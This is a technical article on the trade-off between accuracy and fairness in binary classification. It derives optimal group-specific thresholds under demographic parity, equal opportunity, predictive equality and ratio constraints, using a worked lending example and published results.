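# The accuracy cost of fairness in binary classification: optimal trade-offs under a fairness penalty

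## Classifiers, groups and the best possible accuracy

A binary classifier answers a yes-or-no question about each case, such as whether a bank should lend to an applicant or an employer should interview a candidate. A law or an institution's own policy may require the classifier to treat groups of people, defined by race, sex or age, alike in some measurable respect. The most accurate classifier seldom meets such a requirement, so meeting it usually lowers accuracy. Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, asked how accurate a classifier can be at a given level of fairness, and what form the most accurate one takes.

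Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 500 in each of two groups, and knows only each person's group and whether their credit record is good or poor. In both groups, 80% of people with a good record would repay, and 30% of people with a poor record would. Good records are more common in group 1 (300 of 500 people) than in group 0 (150 of 500). The lender wants to lend to everyone who will repay and to nobody else. If it must also accept the same share of each group, how many extra mistakes does it have to make?

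### Features, labels and class probabilities

The credit record is this lender's only *feature*. A real lender would have dozens, and x stands for all of them together. The *label*, which the lender wants to predict, is positive (1) for a person who would repay and negative (0) for a person who would default. The *group*, a, is 0 or 1, and the *group share* p_a is the fraction of the population in group a, which is one half for each group here.

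The *class probability* η_a(x) is the probability that a person with features x in group a has the positive label. For the lender, it is 0.8 for a good record and 0.3 for a poor one in both groups. The *base rate* is the fraction of a group whose label is positive. In group 1, 240 people with good records and 60 with poor ones would repay, so the base rate is 60%. In group 0, the numbers are 120 and 105, so the base rate is 45%. The base rates differ even though people with the same record are equally likely to repay in either group.

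A classifier's *error rate* is the share of all cases in which its decision differs from the label. Accuracy is one minus the error rate.

### The most accurate rule without any fairness requirement

Suppose an applicant has class probability η. Lending to this person is a mistake with probability 1 − η, and refusing is a mistake with probability η. Lending therefore has the lower probability of error exactly when η exceeds 1/2, and the two choices tie at 1/2. Without a fairness requirement, the decision about one applicant doesn't constrain the decisions about others, so a rule that makes the choice with the lower probability of error for each person also has the lowest error over the whole population. This rule is the *Bayes-optimal classifier*.

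The lender in the example accepts every good record and refuses every poor one. Out of 1,000 applicants, it makes 90 bad loans and turns away 165 people who would have repaid, so its error rate is 25.5%.

Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, write the error in a form that simplifies the later algebra. A rule that refuses everybody has an error rate equal to the population's base rate, 52.5% here. Starting from that rule, accepting a person with class probability η changes the expected number of mistakes by 1 − 2η. For a person with a good record the change is −0.6, so accepting 450 such people lowers the expected number from 525 to 255. For a person with a poor record it is +0.4, so the lender refuses them.

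All this treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. A *false positive* is accepting a person whose label is negative, and a *false negative* is refusing a person whose label is positive. Few lenders would weigh them equally, since a default loses the principal and refusing a good borrower loses only the interest. If a false positive costs c and a false negative 1 − c, with the costs scaled to add up to one, accepting has expected cost (1 − η)c and refusing has expected cost η(1 − c). Accepting has the lower expected cost when η > c, so the threshold moves from 1/2 to c and the rule is otherwise the same. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that may be right to block a large credit-card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

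Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) give a realistic value of c in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Lenders commonly set the cutoff for prime-rate loans at a score of 620. At that score, 82% of people do not default, so they modelled a lender who breaks even at 82%. For that lender, c is 0.82, and a bad loan costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as missing a good one.

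The same threshold appears in decisions that don't involve money. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) studied judges who detain or release defendants before trial. Here c is the cost of one detention, in units of violent crime prevented, and the best rule without a fairness requirement is to detain a defendant when the risk of violent crime is at least c. The "positive" decision harms the person who receives it, which matters when interpreting results about false positives.

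The threshold c applies to the class probability and is the same for both groups, but the corresponding credit score can differ. For example, suppose c is 82%, and 82% of applicants repay at a score of 600 in one group and at 640 in the other. The most profitable rule then uses a cutoff of 600 for the first group and 640 for the second.

Elkan also warns about a mistake in setting the costs. The cost table supplied with a widely used German credit dataset assigns 5 to lending to a bad customer, 1 to refusing a good one, and 0 to either correct decision. Elkan objects that a refusal leaves the bank with the same cash whoever the customer is, so both refusals should have the same entry. Correcting the table subtracts 1 for every good customer, whatever the decision. This changes neither the threshold (5/6) nor the difference in total cost between two rules applied to the same applicants, so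 the mistake does not affect a cost of fairness measured as that difference. It does change the totals, and therefore any loss stated as a percentage of a total.

### Error rates within groups, and rules that use a lottery

The overall error rate does not show which people a rule misclassifies. The *false-positive rate* is the share of people with a negative label whom the rule accepts. The *false-negative rate* is the share of people with a positive label whom it refuses, and one minus that share is the *true-positive rate*. The error rate is π × (false-negative rate) + (1 − π) × (false-positive rate), where π is the population's base rate. With unequal costs, the first term is weighted by 1 − c and the second by c. Menon and Williamson (2017) call the result the cost-sensitive error in *The cost of fairness in classification*, the preprint of the 2018 paper. At c = 1/2 it is half the ordinary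 error rate, so the same rule minimises both.

A *randomised classifier* may accept a person with any probability f(x, a) between 0 and 1. Without a fairness requirement, randomising has no benefit. The expected error changes by f × (1 − 2η), which is linear in f, so the best f is 0 or 1 unless η is exactly 1/2. Under a fairness requirement, randomising can be necessary because a rule may need to accept only some of the people with identical features.

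### Four fairness criteria

Each common fairness criterion requires the rule to accept the same share of a particular set of people in both groups. The *disparity* is the share accepted in group 1 minus the share accepted in group 0.

*Demographic parity*, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues call statistical parity, requires equal acceptance rates among everyone in the two groups. *Equal opportunity*, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires equal acceptance rates only among people with a positive label. In lending, for example, people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in either group. *Predictive equality* requires equal false-positive rates, which are acceptance rates among people with a negative label. In pretrial detention, for example, defendants who would not have committed a violent crime must be detained at the same rate whatever their race. *Equalised odds*,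 also from Hardt and colleagues, requires both equal opportunity and predictive equality.

The lender's most accurate rule violates all four, although it gives the same answer to any two people with the same record:

| Criterion | People compared | Accepted in group 1 | Accepted in group 0 | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | all applicants | 60% | 30% | 0.30 |
| Equal opportunity | those who would repay | 80% | 53% | 0.27 |
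| Predictive equality | those who would default | 30% | 11% | 0.19 |
| Equalised odds | both of the last two sets | 80% and 30% | 53% and 11% | 0.27, the larger gap |

Throughout, *equalised outcomes* means demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates across groups regardless of the labels. This is different from equalised odds, and a rule can satisfy one while badly failing the other.

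To equalise acceptance rates, the lender can refuse people with good records in group 1 or accept people with poor records in group 0. Each refusal adds 0.6 expected mistakes and each acceptance adds 0.4, so the lender makes fewer mistakes by accepting more people. It needs 150 more loans in group 0, where it has 350 applicants with poor records whom it cannot tell apart, so it accepts each of them with probability 3/7. Both groups now have an acceptance rate of 60%, the lender makes 60 more mistakes, and the error rate rises from 25.5% to 31.5%. No rule that uses only the record and the group can meet the requirement with a lower error rate. The *cost of fairness*, meaning the lowest error under the requirement minus the lowest error without it, is therefore six percentage points. The false-positive rate in group 0 rises from 11% to 49%, while the rate in group 1 stays at 30%. The gap in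 predictive equality is as wide as before, but group 0 now has the higher rate.

Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity. First, it lets a lender accept qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other as long as the acceptance rates match, which can easily happen when the lender has little data on one group. Second, when base rates differ, it rules out even a perfect predictor, because accepting exactly the people who will repay produces unequal acceptance rates. Equal opportunity and equalised odds always allow a perfect predictor.

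In their credit data, a lender with c = 0.82 keeps 99.3% of the highest attainable profit with one score cutoff for all races, 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalised odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. Equalised odds can never give a higher profit than equal opportunity, because it includes the equal opportunity constraint. Here it also requires randomness, because one cutoff per group cannot equalise two rates at once, so applicants between two cutoffs get a loan with some probability. Demographic parity gives the lowest profit on these scores, but no theorem guarantees that ranking in general. The lender with two kinds of record also loses six points under equal opportunity, and the loss is smallest when it refuses 100 people with good records in group 1.

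The percentage losses in the FICO example are also a poor guide to what an actual lender would lose, because Hardt and colleagues counted a default on any account. At the 620 cutoff, 18% of people have such a default, while the chance of default on an individual new loan is about 2%. They chose the broader measure because it makes the differences between the criteria clearer.

### A fully known population

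The six points come from the lender's situation, and a larger sample or better algorithm would not reduce them, because the calculation already used the true class probabilities. This is the *population setting*, in which the analyst knows how features, groups and labels occur together and looks for the best rule given that knowledge. Menon and Williamson stress that the trade-off they measure is a property of the problem, not of any technique for solving it. Any further loss in a trained model comes from the method or the data.

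The cost of fairness always depends on the features available to the classifier. The lender knows that 80% of people with good records repay, but not which 80%. A better feature would reduce this uncertainty and change the cost of fairness, in a direction that depends on the criterion. If a feature revealed the label exactly, the error without a fairness requirement would fall to zero and equal opportunity would cost nothing. Demographic parity would cost 7.5 points, more than before, because the lender would have to knowingly misjudge 75 people to equalize acceptance rates of 60% and 45%. The total error would still be far lower than the earlier 31.5%.

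Checking whether an existing rule meets any of the four criteria requires only the joint frequencies of decision, label and group. Hardt and colleagues point out that there are eight of these, and that a decent sample is enough to estimate them closely. The class probabilities are much harder to estimate, because η_a(x) has a value for every combination of features.

### How the theory developed

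The early results concern exact fairness, meaning zero disparity. Hardt and colleagues showed in 2016 how to adjust any existing score after training so that it satisfies equal opportunity or equalised odds with the smallest loss. They also showed that the best such rule needs only the class probability and the group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved in 2017 that under exact demographic parity or predictive equality the best rule compares each person's risk with a threshold that differs by group, and they estimated the resulting loss using data on defendants from Broward County, Florida. They remarked that threshold rules stay optimal when false-positive rates may differ by a fixed amount, but they did not work out the thresholds. In the same year, Menon and Williamson studied approximate fairness by penalising disparity with an adjustable weight. They derived the best rule for each weight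 and studied the whole curve of error against fairness, but they did not determine which weight achieves a particular disparity. In 2024, Zeng and colleagues gave formulas for the best rule at any chosen disparity limit, under each of the four criteria, by treating the problem like the design of a statistical test that must keep its false-alarm rate below a fixed level.

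## Writing the fairness requirement as a penalty

The lender found its six-point cost by comparing a few repairs by hand, which was feasible because it had only four kinds of applicant. With many features, an analyst instead adds the disparity to the quantity that the classifier must minimise:

error + λ × disparity

The multiplier λ is the amount of error that counts the same as one unit of disparity. Suppose λ is 0.3. The lender's most accurate rule has an error of 0.255 and a disparity in acceptance rates of 0.30, so it scores 0.255 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.345. The rule with equal acceptance rates has an error of 0.315 and no disparity, so it scores 0.315, the lower and therefore better score. This is a soft constraint, because it penalizes disparity without excluding any rule. A hard constraint instead excludes every rule whose disparity exceeds a limit δ, and choosing δ is much the same as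 choosing λ.

To write such an objective, the analyst needs a number that measures how far any given classifier is from meeting the criterion.

### Differences, ratios and the four-fifths rule

Let q₁ and q₀ be the shares of group 1 and group 0 that a rule accepts. The *mean difference* is q₁ − q₀, which is the disparity under demographic parity. The *disparate impact ratio* is q₀/q₁. Equal rates give a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1. The lender's most accurate rule accepts 60% of group 1 and 30% of group 0, so its difference is 0.30 and its ratio is 0.5. Both measures also work for the other criteria, with true-positive or false-positive rates in place of acceptance rates.

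The ratio comes from American employment law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice jointly issued *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Under the guidelines' *four-fifths rule*, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate.

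Under the rule as set out in EEOC (2024), a ratio of at least 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the gap is statistically and practically significant, and a lower ratio may not count if it rests on small numbers. An employer may keep a procedure with an adverse impact after validating it, for example by showing that it predicts job performance. If two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. In the terms used here, the employer should reduce disparity whenever it can do so with almost no loss of accuracy.

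On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage race-conscious decisions. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) then removed references to them from its federal hiring regulations. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026.

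The choice between a difference and a ratio changes which rules pass. A rule that accepts 10% of group 1 and 5% of group 0 has a difference of 0.05 and a ratio of 0.5. A rule that accepts 95% of group 1 and 80% of group 0 has a difference of 0.15 and a ratio of 0.84. The first rule meets a maximum difference of 0.1 but not a minimum ratio of 0.8, and the second meets the ratio requirement but not the difference requirement. The ratio tends to be the stricter test where few people are accepted, as in hiring for a popular job, and the difference tends to be stricter where most people are.

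### Fairness as failure to predict the group

Menon and Williamson write both measures as error rates by scoring the classifier's decisions as guesses about group membership. Accepting a person counts as guessing "group 1", and refusing counts as guessing "group 0". If the two groups have equal acceptance rates, the decisions are no better than chance at identifying the group, so a fair classifier predicts the group badly.

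On this second task, a false positive is accepting somebody from group 0, which happens at rate q₀. A false negative is refusing somebody from group 1, which happens at rate 1 − q₁. The *balanced cost-sensitive risk* is a weighted average of the two rates:

B(c̄) = (1 − c̄)(1 − q₁) + c̄q₀

The weight c̄ has the same role as the cost c of a false positive in lending, but the two can take different values. The risk is called "balanced" because it does not depend on the sizes of the groups. Suppose 90% of people are in group 1 and a rule accepts everybody. Used as a prediction of group membership, the rule is correct for 90% of people, even though it treats everyone alike. Its balanced risk at c̄ = 1/2 is 1/2, the same as for a coin flip.

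Menon and Williamson then minimise the risk of mispredicting the label minus λ times the risk of mispredicting the group. The minus sign is there because a high risk on the second task is desirable. When both costs are 1/2, the label part is half the ordinary error and the group part is (1 − q₁ + q₀)/2, or half of one minus the mean difference. The whole objective is therefore

½ (error + λ × mean difference) − λ/2

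The factor of one half and the constant at the end do not affect which rule is best, so minimising this expression is the same as minimising error + λ × disparity, with the same λ.

Their paper uses the unbalanced risk to state the general problem, so readers should check the scale of any multiplier they take from it. When the cost c̄ equals p₁, group 1's share of the population, the unbalanced risk is 2p₁p₀ times the balanced risk at 1/2. A multiplier of 1 in their form then corresponds to 0.5 here if the groups are equal in size, and to 0.18 if they make up 90% and 10% of the population.

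The mean difference converts directly into a risk. At c̄ = 1/2,

B(1/2) = (1 − mean difference)/2

For the lender's most accurate rule, B is (1 − 0.30)/2 = 0.35. If the mean difference lies between −τ and τ, the balanced risk lies between (1 − τ)/2 and (1 + τ)/2, and the reverse also holds. A limit of 0.1 on the absolute difference thus means a risk between 0.45 and 0.55. Exact demographic parity means a risk of exactly 1/2. (The 2017 preprint by Menon and Williamson has one inequality here the wrong way round. A larger difference means a smaller risk, so a difference of at least τ corresponds to a risk of *at most* (1 − τ)/2.)

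The ratio takes one more step. If q₁ is above zero, a ratio of at least τ means that q₀ − τq₁ ≥ 0. Set c̄ = 1/(1 + τ), so that 1 − c̄ = τ/(1 + τ), and substitute both into the definition of B:

B(c̄) = [τ(1 − q₁) + q₀]/(1 + τ) = (1 − c̄) + (q₀ − τq₁)/(1 + τ)

The last term is zero or more exactly when the ratio is at least τ, so a ratio of at least τ is equivalent to a balanced risk of at least 1 − c̄.

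If a rule accepts 70% of group 1 and 56% of group 0, the ratio of acceptance rates is exactly 0.8, so the rule should lie on the boundary when τ = 0.8. In that case c̄ = 1/1.8 = 0.556, and the risk is 0.444 × 0.30 + 0.556 × 0.56 = 0.444, which equals the boundary value 1 − c̄. If the rule accepted only 50% of group 0, the risk would fall to 0.411 and the rule would fail the test.

This equivalence holds only at the threshold τ. B is not a rescaled version of the ratio, and two rules with the same ratio above 0.8 can have different risks. The cost c̄ also depends on τ, so tracing the fairness frontier for the ratio requires a slightly different penalty at each threshold. For the mean difference, c̄ is 1/2 at every threshold.

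The same construction covers equal opportunity. Menon and Williamson compute the group risk only among people whose label is positive, so q₁ and q₀ become the two true-positive rates.

### Discrimination in the other direction

With λ = 0.3, the lender's equal-acceptance rule scored better than its most accurate rule, but another rule scores better still. Suppose the lender accepts everybody in group 0 and, as before, only people with good records in group 1. It makes 275 mistakes in group 0 and 120 in group 1, an error of 0.395. The disparity is 0.60 − 1 = −0.40, so the score is 0.395 − 0.12 = 0.275. Because the disparity is negative, the penalty lowers the score and so rewards the lender for favouring group 0.

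Any one-sided measure has this problem. A requirement that q₀/q₁ be at least 0.8 allows a rule that accepts 60% of group 0 and 20% of group 1, where the ratio is 3. Used to guess a person's group, such a rule does worse than a coin flip, but consistently wrong guesses are as informative as consistently right ones because they can be reversed. Menon and Williamson call such a rule an *anti-classifier*. It looks fair, but the rule that reverses every decision does not. Reversing a rule with mean difference τ gives a mean difference of −τ (the preprint has 1 − τ, another slip). They remark that earlier work with one-sided measures implicitly assumed that the learned classifier would do better than random guessing on the group.

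Their remedy is to *symmetrise* the measure by computing it for both the rule and its reversal and keeping the worse value. Reversing every decision turns a balanced risk of B into 1 − B, so both values are high only when B is near 1/2. For the mean difference, symmetrising means limiting its absolute value. This gives two constraints, an upper and a lower bound, each with its own multiplier. Menon and Williamson's λ is the difference between these multipliers, so it can be negative, as it would be if the lender's most accurate rule favoured group 0. That rule actually favours group 1, so the lender needs a positive λ, small enough that the disparity does not change sign.

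Symmetrising the ratio requirement means applying it to the reversed rule as well. That rule accepts the people whom the original refuses, so its ratio is a ratio of refusal rates, (1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁). Both ratios are at least τ exactly when B lies between 1 − c̄ and c̄, or between 0.444 and 0.556 when τ is 0.8.

The symmetrised test differs from the four-fifths rule applied in both directions. Suppose a classifier accepts 20% of group 1 and 30% of group 0. Its acceptance ratio, group 0 to group 1, is 1.5 and its refusal ratio is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, so it passes the symmetrised test at 0.8. But group 1's acceptance rate is only two thirds of group 0's, which is below four fifths. To follow the four-fifths rule, an analyst needs the extra condition q₁ ≥ τq₀. The same algebra turns this into a requirement that the balanced risk with cost τ/(1 + τ) be at most 1/(1 + τ). In the example, that risk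 is 0.578 and the limit is 0.556, so the classifier fails.

### A weight for each person

Zeng and colleagues generalised this approach. They call a disparity measure *linear* if there is a weight w(x, a) for each kind of person such that, for every classifier f,

disparity = E[f(X, A) × w(X, A)]

Here E is the average over the population, and f is the acceptance probability, as before. Accepting a person changes the disparity by an amount that depends only on that person.

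The weight for demographic parity follows from the definition of an acceptance rate. The rate q₁ is the fraction of the whole population that is both in group 1 and accepted, divided by p₁, and q₀ is defined the same way with group 0 and p₀. So the difference q₁ − q₀ gives each person in group 1 a weight of 1/p₁ and each person in group 0 a weight of −1/p₀. Zeng and colleagues write this as (2a − 1)/p_a, where 2a − 1 is +1 for group 1 and −1 for group 0.

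For equal opportunity, only people with a positive label count. The classifier cannot see the label, so each person counts in proportion to η, and the weight is

(2a − 1) η_a(x)/p_{a,1}

where p_{a,1} is the fraction of the whole population that is in group a and has a positive label. For predictive equality, the same reasoning with negative labels gives

(2a − 1)(1 − η_a(x))/p_{a,0}

where p_{a,0} is the fraction in group a with a negative label. In 2026 the literature still uses the same weights for demographic parity and equal opportunity, for example in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026).

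The lender's four kinds of applicant have these weights:

| Applicant | Share of population | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Predictive equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, good record | 0.30 | 2 | 2.67 | 1 |
| Group 1, poor record | 0.20 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Group 0, good record | 0.15 | −2 | −3.56 | −0.73 |
| Group 0, poor record | 0.35 | −2 | −1.33 | −2.55 |

Accepting every record of one kind adds that kind's share times its weight to the disparity. The most accurate rule accepts all the good records, so its disparity in equal opportunity is 0.30 × 2.67 − 0.15 × 3.56 = 0.27, which matches the direct count.

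The last column implies that, under predictive equality, the quickest way to reduce the disparity by lending more is to lend to group 0 applicants with poor records, because most of them will default and each default raises group 0's false-positive rate. This may seem merely odd in lending, where the bank bears most of the loss, but in pretrial detention it would mean detaining more people who would not have committed a crime.

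Like the disparity, the error is a sum over individuals, and accepting a person rather than rejecting them changes it by 1 − 2η. With the penalty added, accepting a person changes the objective by 1 − 2η + λw, so the best rule can treat each person separately.

Other measures fit after small adjustments. *Accuracy parity* requires equal error rates in the two groups. Its disparity is a weighted average with weights (2a − 1)(1 − 2η_a(x))/p_a, plus the difference in base rates, which does not depend on the classifier. The lender's most accurate rule errs for 24% of group 1 and 27% of group 0, so it nearly satisfies this criterion while violating the other four. Equalised odds combines two linear measures, one for true positives and one for false positives, so it needs two multipliers.

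The requirement that q₀/q₁ be at least τ is linear only once τ is fixed. It then becomes τq₁ − q₀ ≤ 0, which has weights τ/p₁ in group 1 and −1/p₀ in group 0. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) uses this linear form for any number of groups, with one multiplier per group.

Their limits compare each group with the whole population, so they differ from limits on the gap between two groups. The lender's overall acceptance rate is 45%, and each group is 0.15 away from it, but the gap between the groups is 0.30. Ratios differ in the same way. If the lender accepted 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0, the overall rate would be 50%. The ratio of group 0's rate to the overall rate would be 0.8, but its ratio to group 1's rate would be 0.67, which is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

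### Predictive parity and other measures that do not fit

*Predictive parity* requires that the same fraction of accepted people have a positive label in both groups. For the lender, this means that borrowers in both groups must repay at the same rate. The most accurate rule satisfies this exactly, since it lends only to people with good records, and 80% of them repay in either group. The rule with equal acceptance rates violates it, because in group 0 it lends to 150 people with good records and 150 with poor ones, and only 55% of these 300 borrowers repay, compared with 80% in group 1.

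No weight w can represent this measure, because the effect of accepting one person depends on who else the lender accepts. If the lender has made 10 loans to people with good records, 10 more to people with poor records reduce the expected repayment rate from 80% to 55%. If it has made 150 such loans, the same 10 additional loans reduce the rate only to about 77%. Multiplying out the denominators, which worked for the disparate impact ratio, does not help here because it produces products of one group's acceptances with the other's, which makes the requirement nonlinear in f.

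Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, showed that the most accurate rule under predictive parity may refuse the best-qualified people in a group and accept less qualified ones. Suppose 90% of a small group would repay, while the people worth accepting in a much larger group repay 70% of the time. If the lender accepted the best members of the small group, it would have to raise its standard for the large group and turn away many good borrowers. It makes fewer mistakes by choosing weaker applicants from the small group, so that accepted applicants in both groups repay at the same, lower rate. The paper also gives a condition that rules this out: in every group, the people accepted by the unconstrained rule must have positive labels at least as often as the members of any group overall. The lender whose groups have base rates of 60% and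 45% meets this condition easily, because 80% of the applicants accepted by its unconstrained rule repay.

Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, call predictive parity linear-fractional, along with equality of the *false omission rate*, the share of refused people whose label is positive. They handle these measures by first fixing a target value for the groups to share. If the lender requires that 75% of borrowers in each group repay, the average of η − 0.75 over the people it accepts must be zero in each group. This requirement is linear, with weight η − 0.75 for each person. The analyst solves the linear problem for each of a range of target values and keeps the best result, so these measures require an extra search.

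## The most accurate classifier for a given penalty

For a fixed λ, the penalised total is a sum over individuals, so making the best choice for each person gives the best classifier.

### One choice for each person

Write π for the population's base rate. A classifier that accepts each person with probability f has

error = π + E[f × (1 − 2η)]

disparity = E[f × w]

where w is the person's weight under the chosen fairness criterion. Adding λ times the disparity to the error gives

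error + λ × disparity = π + E[f × (1 − 2η + λw)]

The classifier cannot change π, so only the average matters. In that average, f multiplies a fixed number for each kind of person. If the number is negative, f = 1 makes the product as small as possible, and if it is positive, f = 0 does. The best rule therefore accepts a person when

2η − 1 > λw

The left side is the number of mistakes the lender expects to avoid by accepting the person. The right side is the penalty for the effect on disparity. If the two are equal, every f gives the same total, and the right f depends, like λ, on the disparity the analyst wants.

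Suppose the lender sets λ = 0.15 and penalises differences in acceptance rates. Accepting a group 1 applicant with a good record avoids 0.6 expected mistakes and raises the penalty by 0.15 × 2 = 0.3, so the lender accepts. Accepting a group 0 applicant with a poor record adds 0.4 expected mistakes and lowers the penalty by only 0.3, so the lender refuses.

Solving the inequality for η gives

η > 1/2 + (λ/2)w

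*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* still uses this form in late 2026, under the name "λ-fair classifier".

The argument requires that f can be chosen separately for every combination of features and group. Suppose the lender may only use a points system with ten coefficients. Changing the decision for one applicant then means changing a coefficient, which changes decisions for other applicants too. The best points system may differ from the rule above, and its total of error + λ × disparity is at least as high as that rule's.

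### Thresholds for a rule that sees the group

Under demographic parity, w is 1/p₁ in group 1 and −1/p₀ in group 0. The rule becomes one threshold for each group:

group 1: accept when η > 1/2 + λ/(2p₁)

group 0: accept when η > 1/2 − λ/(2p₀)

The threshold shifts less for the larger group, because one decision changes a large group's acceptance rate less. If group 1 is 90% of the population and λ is 0.05, the thresholds are 0.528 for group 1 and 0.25 for the other group. Among 1,000 people, one more acceptance raises the rate of a group of 100 by one percentage point, while one more refusal lowers the rate of a group of 900 by 0.11 points. A changed decision in the small group can therefore add more expected mistakes and still be worthwhile. At the thresholds, accepting a person with η = 0.25 adds 0.5 expected mistakes and refusing one with η = 0.528 adds 0.056, but both add 0.05 units of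 error per unit of disparity removed.

The two shifts cancel when weighted by group share, so the average threshold over the population stays at 1/2. A large enough λ can push a threshold outside the range 0 to 1. When λ reaches p₀, the threshold in group 0 falls to zero and the rule accepts everyone in that group. If group 0 makes up 10% of the population, this happens at λ = 0.1.

Published versions of these thresholds differ by a factor of two in the shift. Zeng and colleagues have λ/(2p_a) in their general theorem, but their corollary listing the common criteria gives the shift for demographic parity as λ/p_a. The theorem is right. Denis, Elie and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification*, independently reached the version with the 2. Their best rule, for any number of classes, multiplies each class's probability by the group share, shifts the result by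 a multiplier for that class, and picks the class with the highest score. With two classes, only the difference between the two multipliers matters, and the rule reduces to the thresholds above. An analyst who uses the wrong version and searches for the multiplier that gives a target disparity still finds the right thresholds, but the multiplier is half as large as it should be and no longer equals the penalty per unit of disparity.

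A limit on the ratio of acceptance rates gives slightly different thresholds. Requiring q₀/q₁ ≥ τ gives weights τ/p₁ and −1/p₀, so the thresholds are 1/2 + λτ/(2p₁) and 1/2 − λ/(2p₀). For two equal groups with τ = 0.8 and λ = 0.15, they are 0.62 and 0.35, which average less than 1/2. A ratio limit favours accepting more people overall, because raising both rates by the same number of percentage points brings their ratio closer to one.

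Under equal opportunity, the weight contains η, so the inequality is

2η − 1 > (2a − 1)λη/p_{a,1}

where p_{a,1} is again the share of the population that is in group a and has a positive label. Collecting the terms in η gives the threshold

η > 1/(2 − (2a − 1)λ/p_{a,1})

Demographic parity adds a constant to the threshold. Equal opportunity instead multiplies each person's class probability η by a factor that depends on the group, and compares the result with a common cutoff. In *Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2019), the classifier for exact equal opportunity accepts a member of group 1 when η × (2 − λ/p_{1,1}) is at least 1, and a member of group 0 when η × (2 + λ/p_{0,1}) is at least 1.

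Predictive equality is the mirror image, with the probability of a negative label, 1 − η, in place of η. The rule accepts a person when

1 − η < 1/(2 + (2a − 1)λ/p_{a,0})

where p_{a,0} is the share that is in group a and has a negative label. At λ = 0.15, the lender's thresholds for η are:

| Criterion | Threshold in group 1 | Threshold in group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.650 | 0.350 |
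| Equal opportunity | 0.667 | 0.375 |
| Predictive equality | 0.636 | 0.313 |

None of these affects the lender's decisions, because every applicant has a class probability of either 0.8 or 0.3. A lender with finer information would have applicants with probabilities between those values, and the decisions for some of them would change.

The criteria differ most at large penalties. Under equal opportunity, the threshold in group 0 stays above zero however large λ is, because lending to someone who is certain to default cannot raise the group's true-positive rate. Under predictive equality, the threshold reaches zero at λ = p_{0,0}, because lending to such a person raises the group's false-positive rate more than any other loan does.

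Accuracy parity behaves differently. With its weight (2a − 1)(1 − 2η)/p_a, the inequality factorises:

(2η − 1) × (1 + (2a − 1)λ/p_a) > 0

As long as the second factor is positive, the threshold stays at 1/2 in both groups, so a moderate penalty has no effect. The lender errs for 24% of group 1 and 27% of group 0. Since 27% is the lowest possible rate for group 0, the only way to equalise the two is to make worse decisions about group 1. The multiplier λ = −0.5 allows this, because the factor for group 1 is then zero and every decision about its members gives the same total. Exact accuracy parity raises the lender's overall error rate by 1.5 percentage points without making decisions more accurate for either group. Yang and colleagues, who include accuracy parity in their general result, describe the optimal rule as a threshold for each group. That description is correct, but it doesn't show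 that the threshold never moves when the two kinds of mistake are weighted equally.

### The general form

Menon and Williamson derived the rule in a more general setting, where costs can be unequal and the classifier might not have group membership as an input. Let g(x) be the probability that a person with features x belongs to group 1, c the cost of a false positive in predicting the label, and c′ the cost of a false positive in predicting the group. They minimise the cost-sensitive error for the label minus λ′ times the cost-sensitive error for the group. The prime distinguishes λ′ from λ, which is on a different scale.

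A person with class probability η contributes (1 − c)η(1 − f) to the first error through possible false negatives and c(1 − η)f through possible false positives. Together these make (1 − c)η + (c − η)f. Averaging over the population gives

label error = (1 − c)π + E[(c − η)f]

and the same steps for the group give

group error = (1 − c′)p₁ + E[(c′ − g)f]

Subtracting λ′ times the second from the first and dropping the constants leaves E[−s × f], where

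s(x) = η(x) − c − λ′(g(x) − c′)

The best rule accepts a person when s(x) is positive, which completes the proof. Equivalently, it accepts when η(x) exceeds the threshold c + λ′(g(x) − c′). When λ′ is positive, this threshold rises with g(x), the probability that the person belongs to group 1, so two people with different features can face different thresholds.

If the features include the group, g(x) is either 1 or 0, and the rule again has one threshold per group:

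group 1: accept when η > c + λ′(1 − c′)

group 0: accept when η > c − λ′c′

The gap between the thresholds is exactly λ′, whatever the two costs are. With c = 1/2 and c′ = p₁, the thresholds are 1/2 + λ′p₀ and 1/2 − λ′p₁. Matching them with 1/2 + λ/(2p₁) and 1/2 − λ/(2p₀) gives the conversion

λ = 2λ′p₁p₀

For the lender, λ = 0.15 corresponds to λ′ = 0.3, the gap between 0.65 and 0.35. The conversion also holds when the classifier does not see the group. In that case, Zeng and colleagues give the weight for demographic parity as g(x)/p₁ − (1 − g(x))/p₀, which simplifies to (g(x) − p₁)/(p₁p₀). Substituting this for w in the threshold 1/2 + (λ/2)w gives 1/2 + λ′(g(x) − p₁).

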